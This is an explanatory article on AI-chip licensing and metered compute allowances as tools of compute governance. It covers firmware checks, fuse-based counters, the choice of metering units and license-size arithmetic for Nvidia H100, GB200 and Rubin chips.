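# Expiring licenses and metered compute allowances for AI chips

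## What chip licenses and compute allowances are

A chip license is a digitally signed message that permits one computer chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of work. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require such licenses on AI chips, the specialised processors (such as Nvidia's H100) on which companies train and run large models. Each chip would work only while it held a valid license, so its owner would have to keep obtaining new ones. The approach is appealing partly because chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies.

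To get a license, the owner of a data center chip sends the chip's identity number to the issuer, the body whose private key signs licenses, and receives a small file. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example of a file that names the chip, carries its own ID number and grants an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which are ticks of the internal signal that times the chip's work. The chip checks the file, adds the allowance to its meter (a counter on the chip) and works normally while the counter runs down. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data center chip, the allowance would last a little under eight days.

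Normally, the owner's software has already fetched the next license by that point, and the chip switches to it. Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licenses so that no job stops because one is missing. The time between one license and the next is the renewal interval. If the counter reaches zero and there is no replacement license, the chip lapses. In Petrie's design, a lapsed chip outputs an error message requesting a license and does no further computation until a valid one arrives. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity. In either case, the lapse does not damage the chip, and a new license restores it to full use.

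### Expiry by date and expiry by work done

A chip license can expire on a set date, or it can allow a set amount of computation, such as a number of arithmetic operations. If a chip sits unused in a crate for a year, a license dated to end within that year expires, but a compute allowance remains in full. If one chip runs at full speed and another is mostly idle, licenses with the same end date expire together, but the busy chip uses up an equal compute allowance far sooner.

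The literature does not always distinguish expiring licenses from compute allowances. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) groups them together as "usage or time-limited licenses." The passage's heading refers to time limits, but its text describes a budget counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps engineers usually count to measure the computation used to train a model.

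Designers have a decent practical reason to merge the two forms. A license with an expiry date needs a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps time through a power cut, while an allowance needs only a trustworthy counter. If the counter records clock cycles, the allowance behaves much like a time limit, because cycles accumulate at a fairly steady rate while the chip is on. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because they come closest to measuring usage time, which is simple to write rules about, and because every AI chip can already count them. Such an allowance does not set a true deadline, since a license that the chip has not begun to use can be stored indefinitely. In Petrie's design, however, switching the chip off forfeits whatever is left of a license it has begun to use.

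### Signatures, firmware and attestation

The chip has to tell a genuine license from a forged one without contacting anybody, and digital signatures make that possible. The issuer holds a matched pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the exact contents of a license. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed those contents. If someone changes one digit of the allowance, the signature no longer matches.

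The chip stores only the public key, which is not secret. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an attacker therefore cannot extract anything from the chip to sign licenses with. The issuer must still keep the private key safe, and the chip must store the public key where nobody can replace it.

Some designs do the checking in firmware, the manufacturer-supplied software that operates the chip's basic functions underneath any program a customer runs. This check is of little use if the owner can load different firmware, so these designs depend on secure boot. When the chip powers up, it verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it, and does not start if the signature is missing or wrong. Secure boot is common on personal computers. O'Gara and colleagues treat chip licensing as closely related to it, but licensing also requires an approval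 that expires.

In attestation, the chip signs a report about itself, such as its firmware version, and sends it to a distant party. The chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so the distant party can verify that the report came from that chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Google, which remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. An issuer could demand such a report before renewing a license.

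A chip license is different from an export license, which is a government's legal permission for a company to ship a controlled product abroad. An export license doesn't control the chip itself, so the chip keeps working even if the buyer later breaks the license's terms. O'Gara and colleagues call the digital license "unrelated" to export approvals. The two are distinct, but policy could link them. CNAS proposed that chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion carry an early form of chip license tied to the terms of the export license, so that those terms could be partly enforced through the hardware after delivery.

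### Why renewal and not an off command

Petrie proposes a deadman's switch, which stops a chip unless its license is renewed. The name comes from the handle that a train driver must keep holding down for the train to keep moving. Letting chips run until they receive an "off" signal would seem simpler, but Petrie objects that there is no reliable way to get the signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding, with no internet connection. Those are the chips an enforcer would most want to stop. With a deadman's switch, a smuggler who isolates a chip also prevents it from receiving its next license, so the chip stops when its current license expires.

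The owner, who wants the chip to work, is therefore responsible for communicating with the license issuer. This communication can be slow and indirect. For an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, Petrie describes the owner collecting the chips' identity numbers and sending them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that the license could arrive on physical media. This is why much of the literature calls the approach "offline licensing". The issuer also doesn't need access to the chip. Petrie expects owners to prefer licensing to any mechanism that gives a regulator remote access for monitoring and control, and CNAS stresses that licensing requires no back door or secret monitoring.

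Renewal is a slow way to stop a chip, though, because a refusal takes effect only after the chip has used up its current allowance and any stored licenses. Unlike a failed off command, which leaves a chip running that should have stopped, a failed renewal can also shut down lawful users' chips, perhaps a whole data center of them. This could happen because of a broken network link or trouble at the issuer. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, to leave time to repair the link or send the files another way. Longer licenses protect lawful users better, but they also take longer to stop unlawful ones.

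### Where the idea came from

Petrie credits the mechanism to two reports of January 2024. CNAS called its version an "operating license" and proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and current and, where the rules required a license, the license was current too. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the license key, which would need periodic renewal, much like the product keys that unlock commercial software. CNAS paired the operating license, which was for enforcement, with verification, in which a chip's user proves some claim about how the chip is being used, such as the amount of computation in a training run. The license would matter when a user refused to take part in legally required verification, or when an owner turned out to have acquired the chip in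 breach of an export agreement.

The other report was a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, the American research organisation. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to "exempt" chips from two export control categories, so the paper started from the idea that a chip with built-in controls might be safe to sell where an ordinary one is not. According to O'Gara and colleagues' summary of the paper, the core parts of a licensing mechanism are the license, the meter, and a throttling action that limits or removes the chip's capabilities when no valid license is present. Petrie turned these broad surveys into engineering proposals, with a firmware version in 2024 and a version in 2025 that spreads thousands of small checking circuits through each chip.

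### What the licenses are meant to achieve

Licenses and allowances are most often discussed as a way to counter smuggling and theft. A stolen chip would soon run out of allowance, and Petrie notes that a smuggler would have to keep filing false applications to keep a smuggled chip running. O'Gara and colleagues see a use in exports to countries where the risk of theft or onward sale is high. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the US congressman Bill Foster (2025) proposed combining time-limited licenses with circuitry that proves a chip's location, also to counter smuggling. Proof of location helps because an issuer can cut off a missing chip only if it knows the chip is missing, and the license itself doesn't provide that information. For the same reason, CNAS wants a system for tracking who owns data center chips, with inspections where needed, and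 Petrie suggests that a regulator who finds chips missing at a surprise inspection should stop licensing them.

A government could also use licenses to enforce domestic rules on AI development, by refusing to renew the license of a company that breaks them. A plain allowance limits how much a chip computes, whatever the workload, so the issuer must learn by other means whether a company has broken a rule. Petrie says the 2024 design aims to switch chips on or off and offers no finer control. In a later paper, Petrie raises the possibility of licenses that permit only approved workloads, but leaves it to future work.

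The most ambitious purpose is a pause. Petrie writes that regulators could delay all new licenses if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues include this in an international scheme, in which a national regulator or a treaty body sets quotas of computation and can deny renewals as risks change, even for chips installed years earlier. A pause requires the least investigation by the issuer, since nobody has to find a particular chip or culprit. It is also the hardest purpose to achieve politically, because it would stop companies that have done nothing wrong, in countries that would have to agree to it in advance.

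Petrie suggests that Nvidia and its competitors might adopt licensing voluntarily if it let them sell in markets that export controls now close to them.

### Intel On Demand as a precedent

Chipmakers have sold locked hardware before. Intel put certain functions into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, left them switched off in some models, and charged extra to switch them on. Intel's product page for the programme, Intel On Demand, lists security features and several accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular tasks such as moving data. A customer could pay once for permanent activation or pay according to use. Activation was much like the first steps in using a chip license. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, the customer ordered a feature, received an authorization code by email, read the processor's identity number, entered both on a website,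 and downloaded an activation key to install.

Intel's technical documentation describes most of the parts that an AI chip license would need. Each license named one processor and was either one-time or metered. The meter, which On Demand used to bill customers, kept a separate count for each feature, in units of one second by default, and a running total of the time the processor had been powered up. An attestation service let an outside party verify both the license record and the meter record. The documented license format has fields for the type, the license ID, the processor and the features, but none for an end date or a ceiling on use.

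The precedent supports the claim that a commercial processor can check licenses and count use, but little more. Intel wanted revenue from optional extras, and a Xeon without any license still worked as a server processor, whereas an AI chip without a license would do little or nothing useful. The adversaries differ even more. Intel had to worry about customers who might want an accelerator without paying for it, most of them businesses with contracts and warranties to lose. Petrie designs against a clandestine project with a billion dollars and, in the harder case, against a state that possesses the chips and does not mind being seen to attack them. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these technologies are generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

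Intel also appears to have given up the programme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports, citing the news site Phoronix, that Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Neither outlet cites a formal announcement or any failure of the locks. Tom's Hardware does report complaints from buyers, who felt that Intel was charging them twice for circuits in processors they had already bought.

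## Choosing what the allowance counts and how large it is

An issuer must choose the allowance's unit before its size. The RAND working paper listed several candidates, including time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory, and allowed for any other measure that helps distinguish workloads. O'Gara and colleagues adapt its table of what each unit would track. In that table, arithmetic counts track matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the work of training a model. Memory traffic tracks the movement of a model's weights and data, and traffic between chips tracks work spread over many chips. Energy and clock cycles show only how heavily the hardware is used.

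Each unit also has blind spots, and existing chips record some units more readily than others.

| Unit | What it tracks | What it misses | On existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Days since a license began | Whether the chip did any work | Needs a tamper-resistant clock |
| Clock cycles | Time switched on, scaled by clock speed | Idle cycles, number format, kind of work | Every AI chip can count them |
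| Floating-point operations | Most matrix multiplication | Integer work, and number format unless counted separately | Counters exist, but users can reset them |
| Integer operations | Matrix multiplication in whole numbers | Floating-point work, which dominates on the newest chips | Counters exist for some integer work |
| Memory traffic | Movement of weights, intermediate results and training data | Arithmetic on data already inside the processor | Counters exist |
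| Traffic between chips | Training or use spread over several chips | Work that fits on one chip | Counters exist |
| Energy | How heavily the hardware is used | Number of operations, since the energy cost of each one varies | Chips and buildings already measure power |

### Time and clock cycles

Rules are easiest to write when the allowance is counted in days, and an expiry date also stops owners from hoarding licenses. But the chip then needs a trustworthy clock. O'Gara and colleagues want one that keeps accurate time as the temperature changes and resists interference with its power supply. They suggest sealing in a battery so that protected parts keep running through reboots, shipping and storage.

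An allowance counted in clock cycles doesn't need a calendar clock. Petrie also chooses clock cycles because they are simple, every chip has them, and AI chips probably contain several hardware clocks, so comparing the clocks could reveal tampering. These reasons depend on the design's limited aim of switching chips on or off.

According to O'Gara and colleagues, Petrie also regards cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training, but the proxy is fairly loose. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a robotics model that an Nvidia team was training on 256 H100 chips. A debugging option that had been left on kept the chips' main arithmetic units idle for most of each training step. Removing it raised utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that it performs, by a factor of 2.5. A cycle meter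 would have counted the idle cycles as well as the busy ones. The number of cycles does still limit the amount of arithmetic, because a chip can perform only so many operations in each cycle.

### Counting operations

The argument for counting operations is strongest when the rule being enforced sets its threshold in operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. If the allowance used the same unit, a regulator could compare the meter reading directly with the legal threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour FLOP as the trigger for a pause because it is objective and already appears in policy. They consider memory and interconnect measures too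 complex and variable for that role, though useful for secondary checks.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these laws have relied on companies' self-reported figures. Such figures can be badly wrong even when companies report them honestly. In one training job on 288 chips, Pedersen and colleagues found that the training software had overcounted its operations about threefold because its formula did not fit the model's design. The software reported 54% of the chips' peak performance, while hardware counters indicated 26%.

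A hardware count, however, needs a definition of which operations it includes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, distinguish hardware operations, which the chip executes, from model FLOP, which the algorithm requires. The two differ partly because chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. For large matrices whose dimensions suit the tiles, Pedersen and colleagues measured 2–3% extra work on average and about 9% at most.

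Repeated calculations make a bigger difference. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. When engineers at Nvidia included this recalculation in the count for a video-generating model, its reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33%. A chip's meter would count the repeated operations, so a law that sets a threshold in FLOP should state whether the total includes them.

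Number format is a harder problem. AI chips can represent each number with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but much faster to multiply. Nvidia rates its current Rubin chip at 4 quadrillion operations a second for training in 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion in 8-bit and 35 quadrillion in 4-bit. The executive order's threshold counted an operation the same in every format. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as formats and chip designs diverge. A meter could give each format its own weight, but somebody would have to decide how many 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, and perhaps revise that ratio as training methods improve.

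Choices about which operations to count can quickly become outdated. The RAND table associates integer units with high-speed matrix multiplication. This was true of Nvidia's older A100, whose peak rate was 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, twice its 16-bit floating-point rate. Rubin's 8-bit integer rate is 250 trillion a second, one-seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point rate, according to the specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. A meter that covers several generations of chips needs to count both integer and floating-point operations.

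Much of the necessary hardware already exists. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. A licensing scheme would add logic to enforce a maximum. Ansari nevertheless classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

Today's counters were built for engineers tuning their own programs. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, describes measurements averaged over an interval, such as the share of cycles in which the tensor cores (the matrix-multiplication units) were active. On some chips the software cannot read every measurement at once, and an administrator can pause collection for the whole machine. The tensor-core measurement also does not distinguish between number formats, so it does not give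 an operation count by itself. Developer tools can read separate counts for each format, which suggests that making the count continuous and trustworthy is a bigger obstacle than the counting itself. O'Gara and colleagues would take the meter out of the user's control and allow a reset only on approved occasions, such as a license renewal.

### Memory, links and energy

Memory traffic and traffic between chips indicate the kind of work better than the amount. The number of arithmetic operations per memory transfer varies with the workload, so an allowance in bytes would permit very different amounts of computation from one program to the next. Traffic over the fast links between chips is a sign that they are working together, either to train a large model or to run a finished one that is too large for one chip. A busy chip working alone produces no such traffic. Both measures could help an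 issuer interpret an operation count, and Nvidia's software already reports them.

Unlike the other units, energy can be measured outside the chip, by a meter on the power feed that the owner's software can't reach. But Kimpson and colleagues, who took measurements on A100 chips, concluded that power readings alone give only a loose bound on the amount of computation, even when the meter is trusted. The energy used by one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. They cite an analysis of an older manufacturing process in which arithmetic and on-chip memory access used between 0.03 and 100 picojoules per operation. Ansari adds that power draw alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

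### What one license covers

The sample license in Petrie's 2024 design grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. Multiplying that by the number of operations a chip can perform per cycle converts it to FLOP. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the H100 has 132 processing units, each capable of 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, for a total of 540,672. The license therefore covers at most 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP on an H100.

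How long the license lasts depends on the chip's clock speed. The H100's tensor cores run at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second (1.83 GHz) in this format, which gives the chip its advertised peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed the license lasts 6.3 days, and at 1.7 GHz it lasts 6.8 days. In a sustained test, the chip averaged 1.35 GHz because of limits on power and heat, and at that speed the license would last 8.6 days. The ceiling in FLOP is the same in every case, because a slower clock lengthens the license by the same factor that it reduces the work done per second.

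Real training runs achieve well below a chip's maximum throughput. Pedersen and colleagues describe utilisation of 35–50% as healthy. If a chip performs 40% of the operations possible in each cycle, one license covers about 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 460,000 licenses. On 100,000 chips, the run would use fewer than five licenses per chip and take about 29 days at full clock speed.

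The total depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The run would need about 920,000 licenses at 20%, roughly the average that Nvidia's reviewers found across a group of the company's clusters, and about 185,000 at the theoretical maximum of 100%. Engineers usually quote utilisation as a share of a chip's peak operations per second, not per cycle. A chip that averages 1.35 GHz and reaches 40% of its peak rate per second is performing 54% of the operations possible in each cycle, so about 340,000 licenses would be enough.

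The same license allows much more computation on newer chips. Each GB200 processor, from the generation before Rubin, can perform about 1.2 million 16-bit operations a cycle. Nvidia's Rubin specifications give no clock speed, so the Rubin figures below assume 2 GHz, close to the GB200's 2.06 GHz. All the license totals assume that chips perform 40% of the operations possible in each cycle.

| Chip and number format | Days per license at full clock speed | Most FLOP per license | Licenses for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run |
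|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 6.3 | 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 460,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 6.3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 230,000 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 5.6 | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 210,000 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 5.6 | 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 52,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 5.8 | 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 125,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5.8 | 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 14,000 |

From the first row to the last, the number of licenses for the same nominal amount of training falls by a factor of about 32, while the time each license lasts hardly changes. The 4-bit rows probably overstate the chips' real performance, because faster formats are harder to use fully. In a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips, Pedersen and colleagues saw roughly the same throughput with a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers as with 16-bit alone. An issuer that wants a firm upper limit still has to allow for the highest throughput the chip could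 reach.

None of this matters much if the license only switches chips on and off. The issuer chooses how long a license should last and multiplies that by the clock speed, and 10<sup>15</sup> cycles is still about a week's allowance on all three chips. If the license is meant to limit training, the issuer needs a separate conversion for each chip model and number format. It also has to limit the total across all of a company's chips, since each chip in a very large training run may use only a few licenses.

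### Why several meters are better than one

A scheme with a single meter depends on that meter being right. A chip that multiplies matrices at a high rate also uses cycles, moves data and draws power, so a false reading on one counter should conflict with the others. Petrie argues that comparing several readings would make tampering much more complicated, provided that a mismatch has a consequence, such as losing the remaining allowance. Petrie rates redundant meters as of medium importance, below firmware verification and protected memory. O'Gara and colleagues argue that with several meters, regulators could also shift attention to another measure if the inputs that matter for AI development change.

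The comparison needs a tolerance, which may be hard to set. Pedersen and colleagues compared the utilisation reported by software with an estimate from hardware counters for 608 training jobs on H100 chips. The comparison exposed two counting errors that affected 82 jobs, so cross-checking does find real faults. But even with those jobs removed, the two figures differed by more than ten percentage points in about one job in six. Cancelling a chip's allowance at that threshold would have cut off many ordinary users.

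Two hardware meters should agree more closely than a meter and a software estimate. In controlled matrix multiplications, after correction for padding, the counters predicted measured utilisation to within two percentage points in at least 95% of cases for every chip and format tested. Real workloads are messier, so designers would need to measure how much meters normally disagree before penalising any disagreement.

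### Matching the unit to the purpose

Clock cycles are the best choice for on/off enforcement because the issuer only needs the allowance to run out after a predictable period of use, and idle time and number format have little effect on that. Wall-clock time would be better if hoarded licenses were the main worry and the chip had a clock that the owner could not alter.

A cap on training calls for a count of operations, with number formats recorded separately. Counting cycles instead makes the cap less accurate, because the number of operations per cycle varies with utilisation. Suppose a regulator wants to limit a company to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s using 16-bit numbers. If it assumes peak performance and issues 185,000 licenses, a company working at 40% utilisation will run out after 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it assumes 40% utilisation and issues 460,000, a more efficient company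 could in principle reach 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Counting operations avoids this error, but does not show whether the operations went into one training run, several smaller ones or the everyday use of a finished model.

An accounting record is more useful if it keeps separate running totals for cycles, operations in each format, memory traffic and traffic between chips, because an auditor could then compare them and apply a new conversion if the law changed. The totals have to survive a loss of power, which is difficult because they grow by trillions a second, and flash memory is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving such a count about once an hour and using a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Records can tolerate some error because a discrepancy leads to an inquiry rather than a stopped chip.

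## Checking a stored license in firmware

Petrie's 2024 proposal is a stored-license design, meaning the chip keeps a lasting record of which licenses it has used. Petrie wanted the simplest mechanism a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, so the design adds no circuits and relies on security features that many chips already have.

The license is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the license's own number, the allowance in clock cycles and the issuer's signature, which covers the other three fields together.

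### From start-up to halt

When the chip powers up, secure boot verifies the firmware before that firmware runs. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a license. Suppose the chip has already used licenses up to number 11 and is holding numbers 12 and 13. The firmware takes number 12 and checks that:

- the identity number in the license is the chip's own
- the license number is higher than 11
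- the allowance is a reasonable figure (not negative, for instance)
- the signature fits the contents of the license and the issuer's public key

If the license passes, the firmware records 12 as the highest number used, then adds the allowance to the meter. The power could fail between these two steps, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that designers must plan for badly timed power loss. If that happens, the owner loses a license, whereas the reverse order could leave a used license valid.

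The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to the license check to look for the next stored license. If none is left, the chip requests more licenses and stays halted. Petrie thinks this is probably simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware does not have to recognise what kind of program is running.

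### What each check prevents

Every check depends on some property of the hardware underneath it.

| Check | Failure it prevents | What the hardware must provide |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's signature is valid | Forged or altered licenses | A public key that the owner cannot replace |
| The license names this chip | Use of one license on many chips | A unique identity that the owner cannot change |
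| The license number is higher than the last one used | Reuse of a license on the same chip | Memory that the owner cannot rewind |
| The manufacturer signed the firmware | Firmware without the license check | Secure boot |
| The firmware is not older than the chip's minimum version | A return to genuine firmware from before licensing | A version counter that only goes up |
| The meter is above zero | Work beyond the allowance | A meter that the owner cannot reset, and a halt that the owner cannot skip |

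The table omits the check that the allowance is reasonable because this check guards mainly against the issuer's own mistakes. The signature already rules out changes by the owner.

Petrie puts the issuer's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it, whereas O'Gara and colleagues would keep it in memory that nobody can modify. Petrie's arrangement allows an update to replace the public key if the issuer's private key leaks. But anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can then produce firmware with a different public key, or with no license check at all, so both the issuer's and the manufacturer's private keys need protection. Petrie also notes the risk that an employee at the manufacturer could slip a backdoor into genuine firmware.

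Some chips already have a suitable identity. In a post on the H100's security, Nvidia says it burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip and keeps the matching public key. For a chip without a built-in identity, Petrie suggests generating a random number once and storing it in protected memory.

The meter and the halt are the least settled parts of the design. Petrie wants the firmware to compare the meter with the allowance frequently, and suggests tying the comparison to operations that a chip must perform often and that are difficult to disable. Petrie gives no specific protection for the halt, because the right one depends on how the manufacturer builds the halt.

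Metering may also conflict with privacy. The H100's confidential computing mode hides a customer's data and code from whoever operates the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this mode disables the chip's performance counters because their readings could reveal what a program is doing. A license meter would have to keep counting in that mode without exposing its readings to other users of the machine.

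### Memory that the owner cannot rewind

The check against reuse depends on an accurate record of the last license used. Standard flash memory is a poor place for that record because other devices can usually write to it. Signing the record does not solve the problem, because a signature shows that the chip wrote the record at some point but not that the record is the latest one.

Petrie's preferred solution is the kind of memory that chips already use for rollback protection, which stops a chip from starting outdated firmware. This memory consists of fuses, tiny elements that the chip alters permanently with an electric pulse. According to Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, once a fuse bit changes to 1, it cannot go back to 0. A counter made of such bits can therefore only go up.

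Fuses make an inefficient counter, though. Ordinary binary counting often resets bits to 0, which fuses can't do. For example, going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, resetting the last bit. A fuse counter has to set one new bit for every step, so 32 bits can count only to 32, while 32 bits of ordinary memory can count past four billion.

Nvidia's guide to rollback protection in its automotive chips, *Ratcheting*, describes two ways to store numbers in fuses. Nvidia writes some fields at the factory as ordinary binary numbers, so a 7-bit field can hold any value up to 127. Fields that change after the sale use one bit per step, and the largest have 32 bits.

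Petrie guesses that an existing AI chip has tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. That limits how many licenses a chip can use in its lifetime, so each license would have to last longer. A new chip could have room for more bits. In the 2025 paper, Petrie calculates that about 2,000 one-way bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

A fuse counter also affects how the issuer numbers licenses. O'Gara and colleagues describe numbers that start at zero for each chip operator and rise with every license issued. For an operator with 10,000 chips, one round of renewals would use 10,000 numbers, too many for a fuse counter on each chip to track. Each chip therefore needs its own series of numbers, with no gaps. It must also use its stored licenses in order, because starting license 13 makes license 12 unusable.

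Writing to a fuse can fail, and a licensing scheme must handle that failure more strictly than rollback protection does. Nvidia's automotive chips check their voltage and temperature before burning a fuse. If the conditions are wrong, the chip continues starting up and tries again at the next startup. This is tolerable for a version counter because the delay only leaves an older minimum version in force for a while. For a license record, the chip should grant no allowance until it has confirmed the write. Petrie's 2025 paper raises the related concern that the high voltage needed for the write comes from a source outside the memory and may not be dependable.

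The same automotive chips can lock their fuses before the main operating system starts, so that no one can maliciously advance the version counter too far. A license counter needs similar protection, because advancing it would cancel a lawful owner's stored licenses. But Petrie's chip may need to start a new license in the middle of a job, so it cannot lock the counter for the whole session. The counter would have to stay writable, but only by the licensing firmware.

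Petrie proposes that a chip with no suitable memory put random data in each license request and accept only a license signed for that request.

### Why switching off loses the allowance

The fuses record that the chip has started license 12, but not how much of its allowance is left. The remaining allowance falls more than a billion times a second, so the chip keeps it in ordinary working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If the chip granted license 12 again after a restart, every restart would refill the allowance, so it has to move on to license 13.

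Petrie's sample license lasts an H100 between six and seven days at full clock speed, so an owner who switches the chip off after two days loses more than four days of use. Each restart also uses up one of the scarce fuse bits. The issuer could reduce the loss by granting smaller licenses, but the chip would then use up its fuse bits faster even without restarts.

To keep a record of the remaining allowance, the chip needs memory that only it can rewrite. It could then save its meter reading at intervals. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a fixed amount to the recorded use at each start, to cover any use since the last save. With hourly saves, each restart would deduct about an hour from the owner's allowance, or less than 1% of Petrie's sample license.

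Rewritable memory brings back the problem that fuses solved, because someone could restore an old copy of the meter reading that shows more allowance than the chip has left. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into one possible solution, which is to put ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply. The enclosure would be hard to design because AI chips produce so much heat.

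### What is public about the H100 and newer chips

Petrie's case that the H100 could support licensing rests largely on a short passage in Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip. The passage describes secure boot with "rollback protection and key revocation". Rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum version, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all the features the design treats as essential. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the memory exists. Petrie acknowledges that it is unclear how much space is left to record licenses. It is also unclear whether Nvidia could open that space to licensing firmware on chips it has already sold.

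It is also unclear where the memory sits. The product brief attributes these protections to the CEC, a security chip separate from the main processor. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a customer notice about the previous generation, describes the CEC as an addition to the security built into the processor. During a shortage, Nvidia offered the A100 80GB PCIe and five other products without the CEC. Those versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation.

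Some A100 boards can prove to a license issuer which firmware they are running, and others with the same product name can't, so the issuer would have to use the part number to tell them apart. If the license record is stored on a separate chip, it is useful only if the processor won't work with a substitute chip, an arrangement that O'Gara and colleagues call component pairing.

More is public about how the H100 starts up, and the process is a decent foundation for a license check. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell, both contain a small security processor. It starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the chip has power. It verifies the next stage of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that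 once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

The kernel documentation also describes a memory called the InfoROM, which provides persistent storage for settings such as error correction and confidential computing. Those settings are meant to be changeable, so a license record kept there would need further protection to be safe. The documentation does not mention spare fuse bits.

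Statements about firmware rollback can be ambiguous. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that for customers using the company's security features, going back from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that Nvidia will not help a customer who installs it.

Nvidia advertises hardware-level attestation for its newest platform, Vera Rubin, "to ensure the system is tamper-proof". Attestation can reveal that firmware has changed but does not prevent physical alteration. The announcement also leaves unclear how much one-way memory the chips have.

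A more open design may eventually make such questions easier to answer. Caliptra is a security block for data center processors, including AI chips. Its specification is public and its circuit designs and firmware are open source, so outside engineers could inspect a license check built on it. A presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies, but a company's role in the project does not mean that its AI chips contain Caliptra.

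### Physical attacks and shared software flaws

Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 paper is more critical and describes firmware mechanisms as potentially vulnerable to sophisticated attacks on single points of failure.

Nvidia's confidential computing feature protects a customer's data from the operator of a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it is meant to withstand software attacks, rollback and basic physical attacks, but not sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia did not build its existing protections for license checks, which have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who can keep the chip for years and study it in private.

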